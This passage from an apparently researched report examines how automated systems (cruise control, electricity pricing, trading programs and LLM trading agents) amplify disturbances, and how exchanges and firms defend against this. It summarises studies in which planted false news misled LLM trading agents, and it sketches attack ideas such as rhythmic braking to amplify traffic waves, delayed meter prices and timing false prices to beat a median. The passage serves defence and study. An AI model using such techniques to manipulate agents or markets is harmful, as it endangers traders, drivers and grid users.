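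Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. They drove each one behind a lead car that changed speed on a fixed schedule, and fitted a formula to the following car's behaviour. All seven were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance.

They then put seven identical cars in a line behind a lead car, all at the shortest following distance. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car braked harder than the one in front of it, and by the last car the 6 mph drop had grown to 25 mph, increasing on average by a factor of about 1.23 per car. The last car was then going too slowly for its cruise control, which switched off and left the driver in charge.

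The formula that Gunter and colleagues fitted is second-order, like the weight on a spring:

acceleration = *k*₁ (gap − minimum gap − *T* × own speed) + *k*₂ (speed of car ahead − own speed).

Here *T* is the time gap the car tries to keep, *k*₁ is how strongly it corrects the gap, and *k*₂ is how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead. The car receives measurements of the gap and the other car's speed up to a second late.

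Without that delay the condition for string stability is fairly simple. If the speed of the car ahead swings back and forth at frequency *ω*, the square of the gain is

(*k*₁² + *k*₂²*ω*²) / ((*k*₁ − *ω*²)² + (*k*₁*T* + *k*₂)²*ω*²).

This is at most 1 at every frequency exactly when *k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* is at least 2. With the published values, that expression is between 0.3 and 0.9 for all seven cars in both settings. The cars would therefore have been unstable even with no delay, though delay usually makes the instability worse. They followed too closely for how weakly they matched the speed of the car ahead. With a time gap of two seconds and no delay, a *k*₂ of 0.5 would have been enough, but the highest value measured was 0.338.

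The gain also depends on how quickly the speed swings. Putting the delay back in, the formula gives these results for the car used in the eight-car test:

| Time for one full swing | Gain between cars | A 1 mph swing after seven cars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.53 | 0.01 mph |
| 35 seconds | 1.28 | 5.6 mph |
| 2 minutes | 1.05 | 1.4 mph |

The quick swing almost disappears, while the 35-second swing grows at about the fastest possible rate. This probably explains the mixed result of an earlier test of a 2015 luxury electric car. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) reported that the car was string unstable, but that moderately long lines of it could still damp some disturbances.

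A malicious driver could exploit this without hacking anything, by gently slowing down and speeding up every 35 seconds or so. In theory, a swing of 1 mph would grow to nearly 12 mph by the tenth car. In practice, other drivers would change lanes or take manual control, and the formula is only an approximation. It seems to underestimate the swings. In a simulation of the eight-car test, the last car slowed to just under 34 mph, whereas the real one dropped below 25. Cars that share data by radio can follow one another closely and remain string stable, but an attacker could then disrupt them with false messages.

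An automated car can also calm traffic. Gunter and colleagues cite an experiment by Stern and others in which a single autonomous vehicle eliminated stop-and-go waves on a ring-shaped track. They caution that commercial cruise control may still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do, but they left that comparison for later work.

The carmakers' code is secret, so Gunter and colleagues had to treat it as a black box. The same kind of road test would work on a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but the result would be less informative, because a learned controller that damps a 6 mph slowdown could still amplify a 20 mph one.

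### Electricity prices that swing too far

The wholesale price of electricity changes throughout the day, but most households pay a rate that doesn't follow it. Many economists would like households to pay the wholesale price, so that they use less when power is scarce. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) shows that passing on the wholesale price creates a feedback loop, because the price affects demand and demand affects the next price.

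The problem arises because the grid operator must set a price before it knows how consumers will react. In the simplest version, the operator assumes that demand in the next period will be the same as in the last one, and sets the price at which power stations will supply that amount. If the price is too high, people use less electricity. The operator then sees low demand and sets a low price, and people use much more.

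Whether the swings die out depends on two elasticities. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which consumption falls when the price rises by 1%, and supply elasticity is the percentage by which production rises. Suppose the supply elasticity is 1 and the price starts 10% too high. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, consumption is 5% too low, so the next price is 5% too low and the one after that is 2.5% too high. With a demand elasticity of 1.2, the price goes from 10% too high to 12% too low, then 14% too high, then 17% too low.

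Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market is stable if the ratio of the demand elasticity to the supply elasticity stays below 1 at every price. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the market in one of their examples is stable even though the ratio reaches 2 at some prices. They also prove an upper limit on volatility that is proportional to 1/(1 − *θ*), where *θ* is the highest value of the ratio.

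This is the multiplier from the first section, although the feedback here is negative. The loop's reaction reduces a lasting shock of size 1 to 1/(1 + *θ*). But if the shocks alternate in direction, in step with the price swings, their effects build up to 1/(1 − *θ*). At *θ* = 0.9, these values are about 0.53 and 10.

Consumers who ignore the price keep the market steady. If a fifth of demand has an elasticity of 1.5 and the rest doesn't respond, the overall elasticity is only 0.3. Roozbehani and colleagues therefore think that real-time pricing threatens stability only when a large share of the population takes part.

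Two simulations covered a day of electricity trading with a new price every five minutes. In one, almost all demand responded to the price, and volatility was about 51 times as high as when consumers didn't see real-time prices. In the other, about 70% of demand was fixed, and volatility was 2.3 times as high. Both leave out the limits of power lines and generators.

Automation is likely to make electricity demand more elastic, because a home battery can respond to a price that changes every five minutes, while a person might not bother. It may also make the response more abrupt. If 100,000 batteries that each draw 5 kilowatts all start charging when the price falls below the same threshold, demand jumps by 500 megawatts at once. Batteries with learned software might learn similar thresholds without anyone programming them in.

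### False and outdated prices

Tan, Badrinath Krishna and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids*, studied what an attacker could do by tampering with the prices that reach smart meters. Their operator is more careful than the one above. It changes the price just enough to remove a chosen share of the last gap between supply and demand, rather than jumping to a new price. Without an attacker, this method is stable.

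Suppose the operator tries to remove the whole gap in one step, and that supply and demand are normally equally sensitive to the price. The attacker multiplies the price shown to every consumer by a fixed factor. In the model of demand that Tan and colleagues use for their examples, with an elasticity of 0.8, a gap of 100 between supply and demand then develops as follows:

| Price that consumers see | Gap after one correction |
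|---|---|
| Twice the real price | 21 |
| The real price | 0 |
| Half the real price | −37 |
| A quarter of the real price | −102 |

When consumers see a quarter of the real price, their price-dependent electricity use rises to about three times its normal level. Each dollar the operator adds to the price also changes that use by about three times as much as the operator expects. The correction is then slightly more than twice as strong as it should be, so the gap changes sign and grows with every step. Doubling the displayed price makes consumers less responsive, which only slows the correction. Tan and colleagues find that this kind of attack can destabilise the market only if it lowers the displayed price.

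They also studied an attacker who delivers old prices. However old the prices are, this can't destabilise the market unless it reaches more than half of the consumers, because those who see the current price counteract the others. The attacker might only have to interfere with time servers, rather than take over half the meters in a city, because many meters share these servers and a meter whose clock is slow will apply an old price.

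Tan and colleagues tested this in a simulation of 1,405 houses with a new price every half hour, using real demand data from New South Wales, Australia. When every house received prices that were four and a half hours old, small errors grew until parts of the network were overloaded by up to 350%. In a real network, circuit breakers would have cut the power well before that. When 65% of houses received prices that were 12 hours old, the swings grew and then faded without causing any overloads. On the twelfth day, a change in ordinary demand brought the swings back, this time with many overloads. An operator who saw the first swings fade could easily have concluded that the problem was over.

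*Attenuating the Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids* (Giraldo, Cárdenas and Quijano, 2014) considers a more powerful attacker and countermeasures such as smoothing the price signal. All this work uses formulas to represent consumers, and no attack of this kind on a real market is publicly known.

### Cost, speed and physical limits

The cases differ a lot in what an attacker has to give up and in what eventually stops the swing:

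| | What provoking it costs | Time for one round | What stops the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shops | Some sales, if rivals don't follow | Probably hours or days | Customers stop buying |
| Ride-hailing | A minute or two offline | Minutes | Riders refuse the fare |
| Cruise control | A slower journey | Seconds from car to car | Drivers take over, or traffic stops |
| Electricity prices | Breaking into meters or time servers | Five minutes to an hour | Price limits, then circuit breakers |

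Slow feedback loops give people more time to step in, but that helps only if somebody is watching and wants to intervene. If the FTC is right about Nessie, its price rises lasted because the people who could have undone them were making money from them.

Physical limits don't always prevent harm. A standstill limits how far traffic can slow, but it is also the jam that everyone wanted to avoid. On a power grid, circuit breakers protect the equipment by cutting off people's electricity. Even when the electricity price is limited, jumps between its lowest and highest permitted values can still overload the lines. Tan and colleagues saw this when they simulated the simpler pricing rule that Roozbehani and colleagues had studied.

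Whether people have exploited one of these weaknesses seems to depend more on profit than on physical danger. Airport drivers said on camera that they had provoked surge prices, and Amazon faces a trial over its Nessie pricing algorithm. Both schemes were cheap and, by these accounts, paid immediately. Attacks on cruise control or electricity prices could do far more damage, but the attacker earns nothing from a traffic jam or a blackout without a separate bet on the outcome. The likelier culprits are therefore people who want to cause harm.

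## How can a model be made to overreact less?

In a simple loop, the loop gain is the product of the strengths of its links. The trend-following program in the first section had a loop gain of 0.5, because it bought 1,000 shares for every one-cent rise and those shares raised the price by half a cent. A firm can't do much about how far an order of a given size moves the price, but it can change what its program reads, how strongly the program reacts and how it learns. Even a small change helps a lot near instability, where cutting the loop gain from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the multiplier. Most of the remedies also make the program react less, or later, to accurate news.

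### Checking where a claim came from

A filter that looks only at the text of a report can't reliably catch forgeries, because a forger can word a false report of an arrest exactly like a true one. Wang and Saxena suggest that agents could act only on claims signed by the company involved, such as a filing with the SEC. But a signed claim can still be false, since the signature only shows who made it, and no system for signing everyday news exists yet. The agents would also ignore true stories that someone else reported first. Checking only which account posted a story would not have helped in 2013, when a false report of explosions at the White House came from the Associated Press's real account.

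Confirmation from several sources is stronger when they are independent. Suppose each of three news sources has a 10% chance of repeating a false story. If they check the story separately, the chance that all three repeat it is 0.1%, but if two of them copy the third, it is 10%. The false tariff headline of April 2025 appeared on social media and then on financial television, so a program that only counted outlets could have treated it as confirmed.

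Wang and Saxena tested whether a team of language-model agents could do some of this checking. False news changed a single agent's action in 75% of runs. The rate fell to 28% when a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, who reported to a trader. It fell to 9% when three analysts studied the company's finances, its price chart and market sentiment, and an aggregator combined their views for the trader. The debating analysts described earlier gave almost no protection because they tended to persuade one another to agree, and the trader treated their agreement as confirmation.

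The false story still appeared in the analysts' or aggregator's notes in every run. The 9% team was safer because its trader received a hedged summary and declined to act on it. The trader might also decline to act on a true report of an arrest. On ordinary news, the team made the same decisions as the single agent for all eight stocks, but only one of those decisions was a trade, so the comparison is weak evidence that the caution has no downside.

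Sua and colleagues redesigned the coordinator in their team of Apple traders. In one version, separate coordinators looked for reasons to buy and reasons to sell. In another, three coordinators each concentrated on a different pair of sources, and a fourth gave less weight to whichever view stood out. The table shows how many percentage points hostile posts took off the month's return:

| Design | 15% of posts hostile | 45% hostile | 75% hostile |
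|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.2 | −5.7 | −5.4 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.6 | −3.6 | −4.4 |
| Separate buy and sell coordinators | −0.5 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Coordinators for pairs of sources | +0.1 | −1.1 | −0.8 |

These results come from the same month of rising Apple shares as before, which favoured any team that shrugged off bad news.

### Averages and medians

A program that reads prices can use an average over time instead of the latest price. If a price jumps by 50% for 5 minutes, a 60-minute time-weighted average rises by only 50% × 5/60, or about 4.2%. Averaging helps less against very large jumps. The price of the MNGO token rose more than tenfold during the attack on Mango Markets, and a tenfold price held for 5 minutes would still raise the average by 75%.

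A median, the middle value when the readings are put in order, ignores the size of the jump. The 60-minute median hardly moves until the false price has lasted half an hour. Similarly, when USDe fell to 65 cents on Binance and stayed near a dollar elsewhere, the median price across three exchanges would have stayed near a dollar.

The drawback is that both measures lag when the price really does halve. After 5 minutes the average is down by only 4.2%, and the median may not move for half an hour and then fall by half all at once. A lender that relies on either will keep lending against collateral that has lost half its value. Inside a feedback loop, the delay can also cause the growing swings described in the first section.

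### Shrinkage

Suppose a headline, if true, justifies a 10% fall in a share price, and if false justifies no change. If 80% of such headlines are true, the justified fall is 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. If forgers then post so many fakes that only half are true, it is 5%. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an estimate towards a cautious starting point, here no change. The table compares three reactions, with errors in percentage points:

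| Reaction | Error if true | Error if false | Average squared error, 80% true | Average squared error, 50% true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 8% | 2 | 8 | 16 | 34 |
| 5% | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |

Caution costs money when the news is real. Suppose a firm owns $1 million of the shares and its program stops selling once the price has fallen by 5%. If the headline is true, the firm can lose another $50,000 on any shares it hadn't sold, compared with $20,000 if the program had kept selling until the price had fallen by 8%. Forged headlines therefore harm even firms that never believe them, because the risk of forgery forces those firms to give less weight to all headlines.

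A program that shrinks its estimates still has to compare them with the current price. If other traders have already taken the share from $100 to $95 on the same news, marking it down by another 5% counts that news twice. The program should also shrink its estimates more when a dramatic claim comes from an unknown source, because a forger can make a claim as dramatic as they like. If it halved every estimate, it would still react to a forged report of a 40% fall as if the fall were 20%.

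### Limits on the reaction

A cap on order size reduces the loop gain in large moves, where it matters most. Suppose the program that buys 1,000 shares for every cent the price rises may buy at most 2,000 at a time. After a one-cent rise, its buying still pushes the price up another half a cent. After a ten-cent rise, its buying adds one cent instead of five, so the gain for a shock of that size falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The cap would also slow the firm's selling in a real crash.

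Wang and Saxena propose capping how much money the program can move based on how reliable it rates a report, so that one unverified report can move only a small part of the money. They haven't tested this, but they compared trading styles on five stocks. False news changed 70% of an aggressive agent's decisions and 28% of a conservative one's. All of the conservative agent's mistakes were on the two stocks it had planned to buy, where it was misled 70% of the time.

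Designers can also limit the model's sensitivity, the most its output can change for a given change of input. Mathematicians call this limit a Lipschitz bound. If each layer in a ten-layer neural network can magnify a change at most 1.5 times, the whole network can magnify it at most 1.5¹⁰ times, or about 58. If no layer can magnify a change, the network can't either. With a limit of 5 for the whole model, Nehemya's false price changes of about 0.02% could move a forecast by at most about 0.1 percentage points. That could still turn a forecast of a tiny rise into one of a tiny fall, so the size of the trade should depend on the size of the forecast, not just its direction.

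Such a limit also makes the model ignore small but informative changes, and it is not much help with text. "The chief executive was arrested" and "the chief executive was not arrested" differ by one word, but a useful model has to react very differently to them.

Making a model less flexible doesn't always make it less accurate. *Black-box model risk in finance* (Cohen, Snow and Szpruch, 2021) reviews research on hedging options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell an asset later at a fixed price. A firm that has sold options offsets the risk by trading the asset itself, and the standard Black–Scholes formula gives the amount. In a test by Ruf and Wang, the firm used 90% of that amount for options to buy and 110% for options to sell. When the firm adjusted its position daily, this rule beat 14 of 16 models, including all the neural networks trained on past examples.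 It beat all 16 when the firm adjusted every two days. The test ignored trading costs and, as Cohen and colleagues point out, it doesn't directly extend to a large collection of options.

Damping means making a weaker correction at each step. In the first section's example, a correction of *k* = 1.1 based on an old reading produced growing swings. Halving the correction makes the swings shrink by about a quarter per step. Averaging the readings makes the information older, so a program that averages its input may also need to make weaker corrections.

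### Limiting what one participant can change

Differential privacy limits how much one participant's data can affect the result of a calculation. Researchers developed it to protect people whose details are in databases, but *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) showed that it also discourages lying, because people who can hardly change the result have little to gain by misreporting.

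The calculation has to include some randomness, so that changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most exp(*ε*), where *ε* is the privacy parameter. At *ε* = 0.1 this factor is about 1.105. A person's average payoff is the sum of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, so lying can raise it by at most 10.5%, and therefore by at most 10.5% of the largest possible payoff. *Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions* (Roth, 2014) gives a slightly tighter limit of 10%.

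The limit assumes that payoffs are never negative, that people care only about their average payoff, and that the payoff depends only on the result. It also assumes that each person controls one input. If ten people lie together, the factor is exp(1), or about 2.7, and the possible gain rises to 63% of the largest payoff. The 120 to 150 drivers who logged off together at Reagan National Airport would have faced no useful limit.

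Suppose a copy of a program is worth $1 to 51 buyers and $0.50 to another 50. The seller asks all 101 what a copy is worth to them, then charges whichever price earns more. If everyone answers truthfully, the seller charges $1, which earns $51, because $0.50 would earn only $50.50. If one of the 51 claims that a copy is worth only $0.50, a price of $1 would earn $50, so the seller halves the price to $0.50 for everyone.

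McSherry and Talwar's method instead picks a price at random, favouring prices that earn more. If one buyer can change the revenue by at most $1, the chance of picking a price is proportional to exp(*ε* × revenue/2). At *ε* = 0.1, the lie raises the chance of the low price only from 49.4% to 50.6%.

The drawback is that the seller sometimes picks a bad price. If the two prices would earn $51 and $40, the seller picks the worse one 37% of the time. With a hundred times as many buyers, the seller would almost never pick the worse price, because the difference in revenue would be a hundred times as large. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, show that the loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of buyers, whereas revenue normally grows in proportion to the number of buyers.

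One drawback is that if lying makes hardly any difference, neither does telling the truth, so people may not bother to be accurate. In the software sale, the seller can address this by making the answers binding. Anyone who claims a value above the chosen price must then buy, so exaggerating is risky, and anyone who claims a lower value may miss a bargain. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) deals with goals that no single participant affects much. If people's values don't depend on what others know, telling the truth is each participant's best choice under its method, and the loss relative to the best possible outcome roughly halves when the number of participants quadruples.

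This approach suits calculations that combine many people's data, such as a benchmark price or, in one of Pai and Roth's examples, the routes a navigation app suggests. It doesn't suit trading on news, because one company's announcement ought to move its share price, and a model that limited every source this tightly would barely react.

### Learning without chasing one's own effects

In the earlier retraining example, each unit of a model's estimate lowered the real average by 1.2, and retraining swung further each time instead of settling near 4.5. The model can settle if it moves only halfway towards the new answer:

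*θ*(*t*+1) = 0.5 *θ*(*t*) + 0.5 (10 − 1.2 *θ*(*t*)).

With half steps, an estimate that starts at 0 goes to 5, then 4.5, then 4.55. Retraining less often while still replacing the whole model wouldn't help, because the same swings would happen more slowly. Half steps can't stabilize a strongly self-fulfilling estimate. If each one-unit increase in the estimate raised the real average by 1.2, the distance from the balance point would still grow by 10% a round, compared with 20% for full steps. When the market changes for outside reasons, a model that takes half steps is still wrong by a quarter of the change after two rounds.

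A trading program can also subtract its own price impact from the price changes it reacts to. If the program with a loop gain of 0.5 subtracts the half cent that its last order added to the price, a one-cent shock ends as a rise of 1.5 cents instead of 2. This works less well when many funds react to the same price. If ten funds each contribute 0.08 to the loop gain, the multiplier is 5. If each subtracts only its own impact, it still reacts to the other nine, and the multiplier falls only to about 3.9.

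Measuring the impact is difficult too. If a program always buys after a rise, the firm running it can't tell how much of the next rise the program caused. The firm could skip some trades at random and compare the results, but it would give up the profit on those trades.

Adversarial training adds deliberately altered, correctly labeled inputs to the training data. In image recognition, it makes attacks harder but usually lowers accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures. The forecasting models that Goldblum and colleagues attacked were only slightly better than guessing, so even a small loss of accuracy could make them useless. Training a model on one kind of false order also may not protect it against another.

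Better evidence supports training against an opponent that adapts. In *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner and Savani (2020) simulated a market maker, a program that earns money by quoting prices at which it will buy and sell. A second program, the adversary, changed market conditions, such as the direction of prices, to make the market maker lose money. The trained market maker became more cautious without any explicit penalty for risk, and it outperformed conventionally trained programs in tests with and without the adversary. The adversary couldn't forge news or place false orders, so the result mainly supports preparing a program for hostile market conditions.

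### How much should a program exploit its opponents?

A trend-following program tries to profit from a pattern in other people's behaviour, so anyone who fakes the pattern can exploit the program. Poker researchers have measured this trade-off. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) built programs for two-player Texas Hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They first observed how an opponent played, then calculated the response that would win the most against that style of play.

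Johanson and colleagues' compromise, the restricted Nash response, assumes that the opponent follows the observed style with probability *p* and otherwise plays as damagingly as possible. At *p* = 1, the program relies entirely on its model of the opponent. At *p* = 0, it plays a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average if both players take each position equally often. They proved that for any level of risk this method reaches, no equally safe strategy wins more against the observed style.

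The next table shows results for a weak program called A60, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750. The researchers chose *p* so that a perfect opponent could win only about 100 from the restricted response.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against seven other programs | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed entirely at A60 | 2,170 | −472 | −701 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | 7 | −45 |
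| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 51 | 0 |

The pure response lost to all seven programs other than A60. Against A60, the restricted response won almost three quarters less than the pure response but six times as much as near-equilibrium play, and it roughly broke even against the other programs. Johanson and colleagues also let a program choose among four such responses during a match. Against two unfamiliar competition programs, it did better than near-equilibrium play when choosing among restricted responses, but did badly when choosing among pure ones.

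Later researchers varied the assumed reliability of the model by situation, so that the program exploits a habit only where it has seen enough hands to be confident. Others worked out when a player can exploit an opponent without any risk of doing worse than equilibrium on average. The player may gamble only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes, not what it has won through lucky cards.

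Poker has fixed rules and, in these experiments, one opponent whose losses equal the player's gains. A market with many traders offers no comparable safe strategy apart from staying out. But a firm can still apply the idea by estimating what its program would lose if somebody faked every signal it follows. If following trends has earned $2 million more than chance would explain, the firm could set its trading limits so that it can't lose more than that to a series of price rises that somebody engineered.

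### Do careful programs lose to fast ones?

Wang and Saxena point out that the advantage of having news fades while a program checks it, but a careful program doesn't necessarily earn less. Suppose a headline appears when a share costs $100. The share is worth $90 if the headline is true and $100 if it is false. Fast programs sell at once, at an average of $96, and drive the price to $92. A slower program then checks the headline and trades at $92, selling if the headline is true and buying if it is false.

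| Average profit per share | Fast program | Checking program |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of headlines true | $4.00 | $3.20 |
| 50% of headlines true | $1.00 | $5.00 |

Forgery therefore makes checking more profitable. When the headline is false, the slower program's purchases also push the price back towards its proper level. This depends on the price staying at $92 until the program finishes checking. In 2013 the Associated Press took four minutes to disown the false post, which left time for a quick check. When the news is true, the price may reach $90 before a careful program has traded. A firm could compromise by trading a small amount immediately and the rest after checking.

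### Defences that attackers know about

Once attackers know a defence, they can aim at it. If a program trusts only reports that name a source, forgers will name one. If it uses a 60-minute median, attackers can try to hold the false price for 31 minutes. Most tests of defences don't allow for this. Sua and colleagues' attackers followed fixed scripts, and Wang and Saxena's 9% comes from attacks that weren't designed for that team of agents. Wang and Saxena did write one attack specifically for the debating team, adding a false claim that analysts had unanimously decided to sell. It raised the success rate only from 97% to 100%, but the rate had little room to rise.

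Some defences still work when the attacker knows every detail. The limit from differential privacy holds even against a participant who understands the method perfectly, and a cap on position size holds however convincing the forged report is. The median protects less well, because an attacker who knows the rule can work out exactly how to move it. Doing so is still expensive, since holding a price 50% too high for 31 minutes means buying from everyone who wants to sell at that price. A firm can make it more expensive by varying the length of the window at random, so that the attacker doesn't know when it is safe to stop buying.

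## What can exchanges and regulators do?

A firm that makes its program react less strongly bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. The ten funds in the first section each contribute 0.08 to the loop gain, which produces a multiplier of 5. Suppose each fund loses $0.8 million a year for every point by which the multiplier exceeds 1, and halving its program's reaction would cost a fund $1 million in missed profits. If one fund does this, the multiplier falls to about 4.2. Each of the ten then saves about $670,000, or $6.7 million in total, but the fund that made the change is about $330,000 worse off overall.

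If all ten do it, the multiplier falls to about 1.7 and each fund is about $1.7 million better off. But any one fund could then gain another $900,000 by returning to its old program, because the other nine would keep the market calm. So someone has to enforce the agreement, even though every fund benefits from it.

A fund can't work out how close the market is to instability, since it knows only its own program. An exchange sees every order on its own market, and a regulator can ask all the firms for their records. Neither usually knows how the models will react next, so most existing rules limit orders and prices rather than the models themselves.

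### Circuit breakers and price bands

A circuit breaker halts or slows trading after a price move of a set size. US exchanges compare the S&P 500 with its closing value on the previous day:

| Fall in the index | Level, if it closed at 5,000 | What the exchanges do |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4,650 | Halt all share trading for 15 minutes |
| 13% | 4,350 | Halt it for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | 4,000 | Close until the next day |

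Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards.

For individual shares, the exchanges use a rule called limit up-limit down, which forbids trades too far above or below the share's average trade price over the last five minutes. For shares priced above $3, the limit is 5% if the company is in one of the main indices and 10% for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and the 5% band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day. If sellers are offering a share at the bottom of its band and nobody takes those offers within 15 seconds, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction. It does the same if buyers are bidding at the top of the band and nobody sells to them within 15 seconds.

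Five minutes is long enough to deny some false reports, as the Associated Press did in four minutes in 2013. But because the band follows the recent average price, a price can move a long way without touching it, as long as it moves steadily rather than suddenly. A share that falls from $100 by $1 a minute stays about $2.50 below its five-minute average, so after 20 minutes it has lost a fifth of its value without touching the band.

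Trading pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Many of these pauses were in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders who keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds couldn't do so while either the fund or those shares were paused.

### Can a halt speed up the fall?

Investors who expect a trading halt may sell before it starts, because they can't sell during it. Their selling pushes the price towards the threshold that triggers the halt, which gives others a reason to sell. The safeguard then creates a feedback loop, which economists call the magnet effect.

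China's experience is the most famous example. On 4 January 2016, its exchanges began using a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day if it fell by 7%. The index reached both thresholds that day. On 7 January it fell by 5% soon after the opening and reached 7% a couple of minutes after trading resumed, so the market closed after less than 15 minutes of trading. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

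China's two thresholds were probably too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop everyone from trading for the rest of the day. In the US, the first halt comes after a 7% fall, and the market has to fall another 13 points before it closes for the day. But two days of data are too few to separate the effect of China's rule from that of the bad news about its economy and currency that week. US exchanges halted trading on four days in March 2020, and the index didn't reach the second threshold on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that these halts had calmed the market without doing harm, although its members included the people who run the system.

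Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing explain in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) how the prospect of a halt could destabilize a market even if nobody panics. In their model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy shares. An investor with borrowed money can't sell during a halt, so the optimists reduce their debts before it starts by selling shares, which the pessimists have to buy. The price near the threshold therefore depends mostly on the pessimists' opinion. The circuit breaker makes prices lower and more volatile, and makes the market more likely to reach the threshold.

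Evidence from real markets is mixed. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) found that under Taiwan's daily price limits, prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit. It found only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower limit, which matters more in a crash. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) compared US shares that exchanges had paused with similar shares that weren't paused. Pauses tended to interrupt the price trend and helped traders find a new price, but volatility and the gap between bid and ask were higher afterwards.

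Market-wide halts are so rare that a model trained on past prices has almost no examples to learn from, and nobody can be confident how it will behave when the market is down 6.5% and close to a halt. A program trained in a simulator that includes the halt rule might learn to sell before a halt, or to push the price over the threshold if it held a bet that would profit from one.

Wider gaps between thresholds would weaken the magnet effect. An exchange could also choose the moment of the halt partly at random, so that traders can't time their exit, but this would make it harder for firms to plan for halts.

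### Trading in batches

Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, as they arrive, so a firm can profit by being a few millionths of a second faster than its rivals. Suppose a market maker is offering shares at $10.01 when public news makes them worth $10.10. It tries to withdraw the offer while nine other fast firms try to buy at the old price. If all ten are equally quick, the market maker loses nine cents a share 90% of the time. It has to recover such losses by quoting worse prices to everyone, or limit them by offering fewer shares.

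Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that exchanges collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price. The nine firms would have to outbid one another, which would drive the price towards $10.10, and the market maker would usually have time to withdraw. A firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news arrived in the last thousandth of the interval.

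Their evidence for the race came from the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index. The two prices should move together, and when they briefly don't, a fast trader can buy one and sell the other. Between 2005 and 2011, firms' heavy spending on speed cut the typical length of these opportunities from 97 to 7 thousandths of a second, but the profit from each one hardly changed.

Batches could also slow a feedback loop, though they don't reduce its gain. With a loop gain of 1.1, a disturbance doubles in a little over seven rounds. If programs react to one another every thousandth of a second, the doubling takes about seven thousandths of a second. With ten batches a second, it takes about 0.7 seconds, which is still too quick for a person to step in. For LLM agents that decide every few minutes, waiting a tenth of a second for the next batch makes no difference, and if hundreds of them sell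 on the same false report, their orders will arrive in the same few batches.

Trials of slower trading have been few, and most tested something else:

- Aldrich and López Vargas (2020), in *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, let volunteers in a laboratory market pay for faster connections. With batch auctions, they spent less on speed and trading cost less. Temporary shocks also disturbed the market much less than under continuous trading, which is the most relevant result here, but a laboratory market is small and simple.
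- Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every five seconds until March 2020. It then switched to continuous trading during the pandemic, so a plain comparison of before and after would mostly measure the pandemic.
- In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most incoming orders by one to three thousandths of a second, while letting some market makers update their prices without delay. Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that this protected the market makers on Alpha but raised trading costs on other Canadian exchanges.

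The Canadian result suggests that one exchange can't fix the problem alone either, because part of its improvement may come from making the others worse. The case for using batches to protect against overreacting models is therefore weak at present, though they may work well for their original purpose of ending a race for speed.

### Limits inside the firm

Regulators also require trading firms and brokers to control their own programs. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires a US broker that has direct access to an exchange, or gives its customers access, to check orders before they go out. Its systems must block orders that would take a customer past a preset credit limit and orders that are obviously too large, priced wrongly or duplicated. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that they meet the rule.

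The EU's rules regulate the program's design in more detail. A firm must test each algorithm before using it and show that it doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. The firm must also limit the price, size and number of its orders, watch its trading in real time, and be able to cancel all its open orders immediately, an ability the rules call "kill functionality". In February 2026 the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, issued a supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading. Such briefings guide national regulators in applying existing rules and don't create new duties for firms.

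Such controls can partly fail, as they did at Citigroup in May 2022. A trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but made an input error that created an order for $444 billion. The trader was able to dismiss a long list of warnings without reading all of it. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order, and the remaining $189 billion went to a program that sold in portions. The program had sold $1.4 billion by the time the trader cancelled the order, and share prices across Europe dropped briefly. UK regulators later fined Citigroup about £62 million.

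The order was absurdly large, so a hard limit on its total value would have stopped it. Selling by many similar models is harder to catch because no single order looks wrong. In the simulated crash described earlier, each of the 400 agents sold at most 300 shares. A broker that hosted most of those accounts could see them selling together, but the usual limits apply to one order or one customer at a time.

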